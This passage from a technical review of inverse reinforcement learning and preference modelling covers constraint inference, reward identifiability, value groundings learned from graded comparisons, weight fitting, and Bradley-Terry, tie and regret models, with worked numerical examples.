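The experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Peschl and colleagues gave the entropy bonus a weight of 0.25 instead of 1, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying all the rewards by four. They did not require the weights to add up to 1, and the normalisation changes the distributions that the rewards define. They also added a hand-written reward for deliveries, which does not correspond to any expert. With that reward included, the agent maximises deliveries minus a penalty for diverging from the experts.

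### Learning norms as constraints

A constraint rules out breaking vases, no matter how many more deliveries that would allow. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the general approach, which is to assume that the expert's reward is known and look for the constraint she obeys while maximising it. If the shortest route to the packages runs through the vases and she always goes around them, something other than the reward must explain the detour. Demonstrations of several tasks help, because the same constraint has to explain the detours in all of them.

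Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer both rewards and constraints from unlabeled demonstrations. Their method groups the trajectories, fits reward weights to each group, searches the states no expert visited for ones that everyone must avoid, and repeats these steps. Forbidding a state removes every trajectory through it from the normalizer Z, which makes the remaining trajectories more probable. Suppose there are ten equally good routes and the experts never take the two that cross a pond. Forbidding the pond raises the probability of each remaining route from 1/10 to 1/8, a gain of 0.22 in log-likelihood per demonstration. The method accepts the constraint if the gain exceeds a threshold.

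Shah and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid with ten trajectories from a simulated expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The method correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but also marked some harmless tiles that neither expert had reason to visit. In 50 repetitions of a similar test, it found 95.5% of the forbidden states when it modelled the experts as two groups and 93.5% when it modelled them as one. Telling the experts apart therefore made little difference to finding the shared constraints, at least on this small grid.

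The method also depends on the experts never breaking a norm. Since it considers only unvisited states, one careless step onto a forbidden tile removes that tile from the candidates. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent softer norms, such as a speed limit that drivers occasionally exceed. It also requires the number of groups to be set in advance.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) trade off task reward against caution about states the experts never visited. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, values each action by combining the expected task reward with an assessment of how safe the states are. The agent can then leave the experts' routes for a large enough reward, at the risk of some unsafe steps. This gives up the main attraction of a constraint, but an agent that never enters a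 state the experts didn't visit may not be able to do much.

Two earlier methods combined norms with a task reward differently from MORAL. Wu and Lin's ethics shaping (2018) learns an extra reward term from demonstrations and adds it to the task reward. Peschl and colleagues point out that it relies on hand-made features and learns from a single expert. Noothigattu and colleagues' policy orchestration (2019) uses inverse reinforcement learning to train an ethical policy, then switches between that policy and one that maximises the task reward, with a balance that an engineer sets by hand.

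Switching makes the agent easier to interpret, because an observer can tell which policy chose each action. But neither policy plans for the other. A robot might head for a package by the shortest route, switch to the ethical policy beside the vases, back away, and switch again. A policy trained on the combined reward can choose a clear route from the start. Peschl and colleagues give up some interpretability to get Pareto-optimal behaviour.

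### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The degeneracy that Ng and Russell named remains even when we know an expert's policy in one environment perfectly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy π under the maximum entropy model:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

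λ sets how random the expert is, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and v can be any function of the state. The expert's behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined.

Suppose there is no discounting and v is 5 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else. The robot then loses 5 points when it enters the hallway and regains them when it leaves, so its behaviour need not change. But if builders move a door so that the same step leads from the living room to the kitchen, the robot still loses 5 points for that step and doesn't regain them, so it will avoid the kitchen for no reason.

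The same penalties can distort comparisons even when the building is unchanged. MORAL compares runs that stop after 50 steps. If a run stops in the hallway, its return is 5 points too low because it includes the penalty but not the later reward that would cancel it.

Fu and colleagues try to separate the real reward from these charges by writing f as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and keeping only g. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, outcomes are certain, and the environment's states are suitably linked. In one test, they trained on a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on g scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a copy of the original behaviour. However, restricting the reward to states lowered the score on a running task with no such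 change, from 1,840 to 892.

The restriction is awkward for norms, which often concern actions. Pushing someone and failing to catch her can lead to the same state, with her on the floor. MORAL's networks contain the same split into g and h, but Peschl and colleagues use all of f as the reward. They report that training a new policy on the learned rewards lowered performance, and take this as a sign that the rewards are tied to the states the imitating policy visited. This problem affects MORAL directly because its second stage trains a new policy on the learned rewards. Gleave and Habryka had trouble at an earlier stage, when adversarial inverse reinforcement learning performed poorly on simulated robot tasks with several different good solutions, however many demonstrations they supplied.

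Extra assumptions can narrow the choice of reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that may vary over time and assumes either that they change only rarely or that they combine a few features. A norm against breaking vases fits the first assumption because it stays the same throughout a run.

### When the experts are wrong

The maximum entropy model accounts for random slips but not for systematic mistakes. Suppose a courier wrongly believes that a short corridor is locked and always takes a detour. The corridor takes 10 steps, the detour takes 14, and each step reduces the reward by 0.5 points. If she knew that the corridor was open, the model would predict that she takes the detour 12% of the time. If she takes it in all twenty demonstrations, the system will infer that she dislikes the corridor, since a penalty of 5 points for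 using it raises the predicted share of detours to 95%. More demonstrations increase the system's confidence in this penalty.

Comparisons do not necessarily correct such mistakes. In MORAL, they adjust how much each expert's whole reward counts and leave the rewards unchanged. If both experts believe that the corridor is locked, both rewards include the penalty, and no weighting of the two removes it, just as no weighting removes the protection for the vases. Predicting an expert's behaviour more accurately would not show whether she dislikes the corridor or thinks it's locked either, because both explanations predict the same routes until somebody tells her that it's open.

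Combining demonstrations from several experts can compensate for their mistakes if those mistakes differ. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the demonstrators share one true reward but may all be suboptimal. For each demonstrator, their method finds all the rewards under which that person's behaviour is within a stated amount of optimal. It then keeps only the rewards that satisfy this for every demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but not enlarge it.

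Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that sometimes offer shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about just one portal and walked past the rest. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward. With their method, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum entropy baseline hardly improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550, because most of its data showed demonstrators ignoring any given portal.

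The method needs a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. If the limit is too strict, it can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. Because the method assumes that all demonstrators share one reward, it also cannot simply replace MORAL's first stage when experts want different things. It could be applied separately to a group of helpers and a group of cleaners if someone has already sorted the demonstrators into those groups.

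### Learning from several environments

Observing experts who share a reward in different environments reduces the ambiguity further. In the house with the moved door, an expert would walk into the kitchen without hesitation, which contradicts the 5-point charge. Rolland and colleagues turn this into an exact test. Two experts with the same reward act in two environments, and each policy determines the reward except for one free number per state. Both sets of numbers must produce the same reward, so they must satisfy an equation for every state and action. If these equations leave only one number free, the reward is known up to an added constant. The researchers express this as a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities, which a computer can check.

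The test always fails if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. The expert's actions do not affect the chance of rain, so they cannot reveal whether the expert likes rain for its own sake. This may be harmless, because a robot could not act on that preference either.

MORAL's helper and cleaner have different rewards, so one's demonstrations don't provide this kind of evidence about the other's reward. Each would have to demonstrate in several environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave a reward ambiguous even with unlimited ideal feedback, and finds the same dependence across 200 random layouts. For example, if no sensible route in a house passes near a vase, nobody's trajectories there will show how much vases matter.

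Designers can therefore gain more by rearranging the house than by recording more runs in it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a method for choosing the arrangement in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment that should reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward and collects a demonstration there.

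They tried this on sets of 100 random mazes. With 20 demonstrations, a version that skipped the initial cycle was as accurate as going through the mazes in turn was with 100. The version with the initial cycle, for which they prove guarantees, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

In another experiment, they trained on ten environments that differed to varying degrees and tested on 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the worst-case loss was 0.126 when the algorithm chose the environments from the start, 0.196 when it took them in turn, and 0.244 when it stayed in one. Copying the expert's actions from one environment gave 0.200, better than inferring a reward from that environment. The inferred reward transferred better than the copied policy, as rewards are supposed to, only when the demonstrations came from varied environments.

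These experiments used small environments and simulated experts who followed the assumed model exactly. Using simulated experts matters because the algorithm often chose mazes with no reachable goal. A simulated expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the ordinary cells. A human expert would probably stop, and the algorithm might wrongly infer that she prefers the cell where she stopped.

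## Learning what each value means and how much it counts

A reward learned from one expert's demonstrations mixes everything that expert cares about. If MORAL puts a weight of 0.7 on the helper's reward, we know whose behaviour the owner prefers, but not whether she likes the helper's kindness or his caution around vases. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want weights on named values, so they swap the roles of demonstrations and comparisons. Their system learns what each value means from comparisons, then infers how much each value counts for a person from her behaviour.

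In the first stage, experts compare pairs of trajectories with respect to a single value and grade how much better one is than the other. The system fits a separate neural network to the grades for each value, and these networks together form the grounding. In the second stage, the system keeps the grounding fixed and fits a person's value weights to their behaviour. Designers who already have a grounding, such as one from questionnaires, can go straight to fitting weights.

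### Why demonstrations do not define a value

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that an expert's demonstrations of a value may not show how it ranks the actions the expert didn't choose. Their example has one state and three actions, a, b and c. If the expert always chooses a, any reward that scores a highest will fit, whether it puts b above c or c above b.

The order of the remaining actions matters once there is a second value. Suppose the true scores are these:

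| Action | Safety | Speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An expert demonstrating safety always chooses a, and one demonstrating speed always chooses c. Neither chooses b, although b is the best action for someone who cares equally about both values. A reward that gives b only 1 point on each value fits the demonstrations just as well, and an agent trained on it would never choose b. People often want compromises like b when values conflict, but demonstrations of one value at a time tend to leave them out.

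An expert who sometimes makes mistakes would reveal a little about b and c, but only through those mistakes. With comparisons, the system can ask directly which of the two is safer.

### Grading one value at a time

For each pair of trajectories τ and τ′, the expert supplies a label y between 0 and 1. If A(τ) is the alignment of τ with the value in question, the label should be

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

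A label of 0.5 means the two trajectories serve the value equally well, and a label near 1 means τ serves it much better. The label depends only on the difference between the two alignments. In the earlier route example, the highway scores 0.8 higher than the city route on sustainability, which gives a label of 0.69. The city route scores 0.3 higher on efficiency, which gives 0.57.

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Here it measures the strength of a preference, although researchers normally use it for the probability that someone picks τ. A label of 0.69 records how much more sustainable the expert finds the highway, and she would give the same label every time.

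The network starts with arbitrary rewards. Putting its scores for the two trajectories into the same formula gives a prediction p, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss over all N pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals y for every pair. For the highway's label of 0.69, the pair contributes 0.62 to the sum if p is 0.69, but 0.79 if p is 0.9, so training penalises the network for exaggerating the difference. If the expert had only answered "better", y would be 1 and the pair would contribute −log p, which keeps shrinking as p approaches 1. Training would then keep increasing the difference for as long as it ran.

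Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three results about this procedure. One is that the learned scores of all the trajectories in the data differ from the true scores by the same constant, provided a chain of comparisons connects the trajectories. This result assumes that the labels are exact, that the network can represent the true reward, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. The proof works along the chain: if trip A's score is 3 points too high and the learned difference between A and B is correct, B's score must also be 3 points too high, and so must the score of any trip compared with B. Without a chain, two groups of trips could be off by different amounts, and comparisons between the groups would be wrong.

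According to another proposition, a learned grounding is good enough for trade-offs if the learned scores on every value are the true scores multiplied by one common positive number, plus a constant that may differ from value to value. Any weighted sum of the learned scores then ranks trajectories in the same order as the true scores would with the same weights, because the constants shift all trajectories equally and the common factor scales all the differences in proportion.

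If the true reward is a weighted sum of n features, comparisons among n + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it exactly, even for trajectories that nobody compared. With fuel, discomfort and time as features, four trips are enough, because they supply three independent differences for three unknown weights. Four trips along the same type of road would not be enough, because they would differ only in length. This is a best case with perfect labels, and the authors expect real datasets to need many more comparisons.

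### Why the size of the scores matters

In the second result, the factor must be the same for every value. Suppose the system learns the efficiency scores correctly but halves the sustainability scores, so that the city route gets −1.0 and the highway −0.6. For the traveller with weights (2, 1), the totals become −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, instead of −5.6 and −5.4. She would now get the city route instead of the highway, even though the system still ranks the two routes correctly on each value. Better-or-worse answers about single values could not reveal this error, but graded answers could, because halving the scores changes the predicted label for the highway from 0.69 to 0.60.

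Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of this for language models. Suppose one model answers a first prompt better and another model answers a second prompt better. Two developers can agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Any training method that uses only their better-or-worse judgments must choose the same model for both developers, because those judgments are identical, and the choice will be wrong for one of them. The route example has the same problem, with values in place of prompts. The proof does not cover comparisons of whole trajectories on all values at once, such as those MORAL uses, because those judgments depend on how people trade values off.

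We can still learn about relative sizes within one value from better-or-worse answers, because a trajectory's score is a sum. If an expert finds three kilometres of motorway as sustainable as two kilometres of city street, each kilometre of street must be 1.5 times as bad for sustainability as a kilometre of motorway. Enough such comparisons could determine everything about the sustainability reward except its overall unit. But questions about sustainability alone cannot determine the size of that unit relative to the unit for efficiency.

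A human expert may not be able to say this either. She may know that the highway is clearly more sustainable but have no obvious reason to call its lead 0.8 rather than 0.4. The label formula sets the scale by convention, defining a lead of one unit as one that deserves a label of 0.73. A simulated expert follows this convention perfectly because a program calculates its labels from the true reward. Designers would have to teach the convention to a human expert, perhaps by showing her a few labeled pairs.

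Fitting the weights afterwards limits the damage from a wrong unit. If the sustainability scores come out half as large as they should be, the second stage can double the weight on sustainability, and the predictions stay the same. But the traveller's weights, scaled to add up to 1, would then be (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.67, 0.33), wrongly suggesting that she cares equally about both values. Weights from another source, such as a questionnaire, would not compensate for the wrong unit, so they would lead to wrong choices as well as a wrong description.

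### Grades from real people

Where experts cannot supply precise labels, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum, and putting the ratings into the formula in place of the alignments:

y = exp(rating of τ) / (exp(rating of τ) + exp(rating of τ′))

Ratings of 4 and 3 give a label of 0.73, so each rating point becomes one unit of reward. The choice of rating scale therefore matters, because the largest possible difference is 4 units on a five-point scale but 9 on a ten-point scale.

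Using the same scale for every value doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a rater uses the whole five-point scale for each value, giving the city route 5 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability, and the highway the reverse. Both leads are 4 points, although the true leads were 0.3 and 0.8. With weights (2, 1), the city route wins by 11 to 7, again the wrong choice. Ratings can replace graded labels only if a point represents the same amount of alignment on every value.

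Whitfill and Slocum reject basic rating scales for a related reason, which is that a 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a 1 out of 5. They ask people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. Five raters judged more than 25,000 pairs this way and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than picking the better answer. In a smaller experiment, raters also chose between two models that differed on three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model the rater preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on better-or-worse answers. The payments were hypothetical, but the amounts still gave useful information about trade-offs.

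Measuring the values in money would give them a common unit, but it would also mix the two stages. A traveller who hardly cares about sustainability would pay little even for a large improvement in it. Her answer would reflect both what sustainability means and how much it counts for her, while the first stage is supposed to learn only the meaning.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, tested graded answers to questions about overall preference. Participants watched pairs of videos of a robot serving a drink and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. The researchers assume the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward, up to a personal threshold at which someone pushes it to the end. Their system learns this threshold along with the weights. A version for single values would need a threshold for each value, because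 people may well push the slider to the end for a small difference in efficiency but only for a large one in sustainability.

In user studies with 18 and 14 people, the system predicted a participant's further answers better after ten slider answers than after ten choices between "A", "B" and "about equal". But participants did not rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use. Their answers also seem to have been noisy. After pilot trials, the researchers set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.35, on a slider that runs from −1 to 1. With that much noise, someone with a mild preference of 0.3 would put the slider on the wrong side of the middle about one time in five.

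### Testing the learned meanings

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the first stage in two simulated environments, using labels that a program calculated from known rewards. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. The environment has seven actions and 1,200 states, which describe conditions such as the fire's intensity and the firefighter's health. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, and proximity means saving lives above all else. For example, containing a fire earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. Evacuating people earns 1 for proximity, unless it leaves the firefighter incapacitated or there is nobody to evacuate. It earns less for professionalism as the fire gets more intense.

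The reward table also shows how easily errors can enter a hand-written grounding. According to the paper, evacuating is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the formula in the table seems to subtract 0.1 when knowledge is good. A network trained on labels from this table would learn the error too.

For each value, the researchers drew 10,000 pairs from a pool of 9,000 trajectories, each 50 steps long and made up mostly of random actions. They then combined the learned rewards using six weightings and compared the results with the true rewards on 1,000 new pairs. They counted a prediction as correct if the same trajectory scored higher under both the learned and true rewards, or if the two trajectories were within 0.04 of each other under both. Accuracy ranged from 98.7% to 99.5%.

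Roadworld uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments as states. The values are sustainability, measured by fuel use; comfort, measured by a discomfort score that is higher on faster roads; and efficiency, measured by travel time. After training on 7,000 comparisons per value, the learned rewards predicted 100% of the preferences under all ten weightings. This was an easy task, because the neural network received fuel, discomfort and time as inputs, and the true reward for each value was one of them.

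Neither test shows that graded labels can recover the right scale by themselves, because the networks' design already supplied it. The Firefighters network can only produce rewards between −1 and 1, the same range as the true rewards, which the authors say is why the learned rewards had the right range. In Roadworld, the network's weights on its inputs must add up to 1, as the true ones do. Designers working on a real problem would not know the true range.

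The exact labels also carry more information than a person could supply. Small differences in reward can add up to many points over 50 steps. A lead of 5 points gives a label of 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995, but a person would probably call both "much better".

The number of comparisons is another obstacle. At the pace of the raters in Christiano's experiments, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours for each value. Those raters only picked the better of two short clips, so grading whole trajectories would presumably take much longer.

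In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept answers of "better", "worse" or "equal" instead of grades. They learn the grounding and the weights together, so people's overall preferences inform the trade-offs. In a smaller version of Firefighters, the learned grounding agreed with the simulated people on 97% of comparisons about professionalism and 95% of those about proximity. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, had already used such answers with real data on train travel. But each decision was a one-off choice between whole trips, so the study did not test learning from sequences of actions.

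### Fitting the weights to behaviour

The second stage looks for weights under which an agent would behave as the person does. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure behaviour by how often someone takes each action in each state. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose arbitrary starting weights, and count how often the person takes each action in each state.
2. Combine the learned value rewards into a single reward, using the current weights.
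3. Work out how someone with that reward would act. Soft value iteration gives each action a score Q(s, a), which is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)), and the probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so better actions are more likely but not certain.
4. Calculate how often such a person would take each action in each state, by starting from the initial states and following the probabilities forward one step at a time.
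5. Adjust the weights to bring these expected counts closer to the observed ones, and return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 come from Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who extended Ziebart's maximum entropy method to rewards computed by neural networks. In their version, the gap between the expert's visits to a state and the expected visits serves as an error signal for training the network. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have only one number per value left to fit, so their second stage is essentially Ziebart's original method with value rewards in place of features such as miles of motorway. The weight on value i changes in proportion to

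Σ (μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a)) Rᵢ(s, a)

where μ is the person's count for a state and action, μ̂ is the expected count under the current weights, and Rᵢ is the reward for value i. This sum is the person's average score on the value minus the model's, so the weights stop changing once the two averages agree on every value.

Suppose a traveller takes the highway on seven trips out of ten. Her average scores are −2.01 for efficiency and −1.44 for sustainability. With both weights at 0.5, the model takes the highway 56% of the time and averages −1.97 and −1.55. Its efficiency score is higher than hers and its sustainability score is lower, so the update lowers the efficiency weight and raises the sustainability weight. If the steps are small, the updates continue until the weights reach about 0.25 for efficiency and 1.15 for sustainability, where the model also takes the highway 70% of the time.

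However, if both weights start at 1, they end up at about 0.86 and 1.38, which predict the same behaviour. A single repeated choice gives one equation for two unknown weights. To determine both, the system needs data on the traveller's choices between routes with different trade-offs, such as one that saves a lot of time for a little extra fuel.

### How well the weights came back

In Firefighters, the researchers simulated six agents with weights on professionalism and proximity ranging from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2. Using the learned grounding, the algorithm recovered every weight to within 0.002. For example, it estimated weights of (0.4, 0.6) as (0.401, 0.601). The learned value systems predicted more than 99% of preferences between random trajectories, although the second stage had used only the agents' own behaviour.

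These agents were ideal subjects because they chose their actions by the same soft value iteration that the algorithm assumes. The researchers also calculated each agent's visit counts directly from its true policy, so the algorithm did not have to learn from a limited set of demonstrations.

The reported results give a rough estimate of how much this helped. Changing a weight by 0.2 changed an agent's average professionalism score by about 0.13. Averages over 1,000 sampled runs typically varied by about 0.04 between repetitions. With only 50 recorded runs, the sampling error would be about 0.18, so it would be hard to tell an agent with a professionalism weight of 0.4 from one with a weight of 0.6. A fire department might have trouble recording even 50 comparable fires for one firefighter.

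In Roadworld, the learned policies matched the agents' visit counts exactly in every repetition, but several of the weights were wrong. The weights below are in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
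| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to correlation between values. For the same distance, a primary road takes 12 units of fuel and about 14 of time, while a residential street takes 20 and 67. Drivers who switch from residential streets to primary roads therefore save both fuel and time, and their routes don't show which of the two they wanted to save. The algorithm can shift weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing the routes. Comfort is easier to identify because the faster roads are less comfortable.

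Correlation is probably only part of the explanation, because the two tests also differ in how the agents choose. Firefighters sometimes take worse actions, and how often they do changes smoothly with the weights, so each set of weights produces its own pattern of visits. Roadworld drivers always take the best route. A small change in their weights usually changes none of their routes, so a range of weights fits their behaviour perfectly and the algorithm can't identify the true ones. It might have recovered the weights more accurately if drivers had sometimes taken the second-best route. No test combined correlated values with noisy choices, so the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

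The errors hardly matter for predicting routes on the same roads. They matter more if someone reads the weights as a description of the driver. The driver in the first row does not care about sustainability at all, but it receives about 15% of the total learned weight.

The predictions can also fail if the correlation changes. Suppose the city opens a steep new road that raises this driver's efficiency score by 0.2 but lowers her sustainability score by 0.7, with no difference in comfort. Under her true weights, the new road raises her total score by 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.134, so she takes it. Under the learned weights, the efficiency gain adds 0.447 × 0.2 = 0.089 but the sustainability loss subtracts 0.148 × 0.7 = 0.104, so the system predicts she will avoid it. More recordings of her driving on the old roads would not correct this, but asking her to compare a fast route that uses more fuel with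 a slow one that uses less might.

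## Modelling how people answer comparisons

Asking the driver to compare a fast route with an economical one could correct the weights learned for her, but what the system learns from her reply depends on which of three wordings researchers use for the question.

In MORAL, a person says which trajectory she prefers. Her answer depends on what each trajectory achieves and how much she cares about each achievement. If the system already has a reward for each aim, it can infer her value weights from the answer. She doesn't need to know what a reward or a weight is, but she has to resolve the conflict between the aims herself.

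Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also ask which trajectory better serves a named value. The answer is evidence about the grounding but not about the weights, because a driver who doesn't care about sustainability can still see which trip used less fuel. She has to put her own priorities aside and answer once for every value.

A third kind of question states the weights, such as "Which trip is better if safety counts for 70% and speed for 30%?" In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) attach weights to every comparison and learn one reward per aim from the replies. Unlike answers to questions about single values, these replies can show how large the rewards for different aims are relative to each other, though they don't show the person's own weights. Drago and colleagues object that such questions burden people further, because they must first quantify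 how good each trip is on each aim and then combine the numbers. The person and the system must also agree on units before "70%" means much. Mu and colleagues avoided these difficulties by using a simulated expert, which calculated its answers from the true rewards.

If the stated weights are 100% and 0%, the question is again about a single value. Mu and colleagues prove that such questions are enough to find every Pareto-optimal policy, including those that weighted sums miss. The robot that delivers four packages and helps four people is an example. It helps more people than the full-time courier and delivers more than the full-time helper, so neither beats it on both values.

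### From an answer to a posterior

To use a reply to "Which do you prefer?", the system needs a preference model. The Bradley-Terry model, which served above as a formula for graded labels, dates from 1952 and is still the standard choice in recent work such as *PrefO2O* (2026). Here it gives the probability of each answer. If R(A) and R(B) are the vectors of returns for two trajectories, and w·R(A) is the weighted sum for A, then

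P(A preferred | w) = exp(w·R(A)) / (exp(w·R(A)) + exp(w·R(B)))

As with the labels, only the difference between the two sums matters.

Bayes' rule then updates the distribution over weights. The posterior probability of w is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of every answer so far:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × … × P(answer n | w)

Suppose an owner's weights on deliveries and helping are either (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), and the two hypotheses are initially equally likely. The robot shows her two runs, one with returns of (3, 0) and the other with (0, 3). Under the first hypothesis, the runs score 2.4 and 0.6, so she picks the first run with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)) = 0.86. Under the second hypothesis, she picks it with probability 0.14. If she picks the first run, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.86. If she is asked again,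 picking the same run would raise it to 0.97, and picking the other would return it to 0.5.

The average weight on deliveries, which MORAL would use for training, goes from 0.5 to 0.71 after one answer and 0.78 after two.

MORAL considers every vector of non-negative weights with a length of at most 1, rather than just two hypotheses. Summing over all of them exactly is impractical, so Peschl and colleagues draw samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its simplest form, the computer starts at some weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that makes the answers more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the answers' new probability divided by their old one. For example, after one answer in favour of the first run, going from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3) lowers the probability of that answer from 0.86 to 0.77,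 so the computer accepts the change 90% of the time. In the long run, it visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability, so the average of the visited weights approximates the posterior average.

### Reward scale as assumed consistency

Learning larger rewards amounts to assuming that the person makes fewer mistakes, so a single answer moves the posterior further, as the normalisation example showed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the noise level, so the answers alone cannot separate the two.

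In MORAL, the length of the weight vector has this effect too. Weights of (0.4, 0.1) rank all trajectories in the same order as (0.8, 0.2), but they predict that the owner picks the first run 71% of the time instead of 86%. The posterior can therefore fit an erratic owner by shifting towards shorter vectors. It can't use vectors longer than 1 to fit an unusually consistent owner, which is another reason why the normalisation of the learned rewards matters.

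Mistakes can also be informative. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. A person who compares outcomes and never errs will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. In this setting, only the frequency of her mistakes could show how much the prize is worth to her.

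### Ties and slips

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow the answer "equally good". The easiest fix, which *RENEW* (2026) and Mu's group both adopt, is to count a tie as half an answer for each trajectory. A tie between the (3, 0) and (0, 3) runs then favours equal weights over either of the owner's two hypothetical weightings by a factor of about 1.4. This makes sense if she finds the runs equally good. But Mu and colleagues also use the tie label for ambiguous judgements, and an owner who can't decide hasn't said that her weights are equal.

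Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) sets out the formulas for both. If A leads B by a score of x, the Davidson model gives

P(tie) = ν / (exp(x/2) + exp(−x/2) + ν)

and leaves the odds between A and B as they were in Bradley-Terry. The Rao-Kupper model assumes that people cannot perceive differences below some threshold, which gives

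P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−x))

The choice between the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models affects how much the system learns from clear answers. With ν = 1 and θ = 2, both models predict a tie one time in three when the trajectories are equally good. After one answer favouring the (3, 0) run, the first hypothesis has probability 0.86 under Davidson and 0.91 under Rao-Kupper. The Rao-Kupper figure is higher because, under that model, a person who chooses has probably noticed a sizeable difference.

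*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both models to a method that trains language models directly on comparisons. According to Drago and colleagues, this let the training data include ties without the performance loss they cause in the standard method.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that mistakes become extremely rare when one trajectory is much better, but people sometimes press the wrong button even on easy questions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) questions this noise assumption and, where a language model supplies the answers, uses a noiseless response model as an alternative.

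For human raters, Christiano's group instead assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the probability of the first hypothesis after one answer from 0.86 to 0.82, so the assumption has little effect when rewards are small. When rewards are large, it limits the effect of a mistaken answer, because the less likely answer keeps a probability of at least 0.05 however much the rewards differ. A single answer can therefore multiply the odds by at most 0.95/0.05 = 19.

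### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

So far, the score of a trajectory has been the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so Bradley-Terry predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, though most people would surely prefer the first.

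Their alternative replaces the return with regret, which measures how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done:

regret = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s. An optimal step adds nothing to the regret. Each step away from the goal adds 2, one point for the step and one for the extra distance, so the second clip has a regret of 4. With regret in the formula, the probability of preferring the first clip is 98%.

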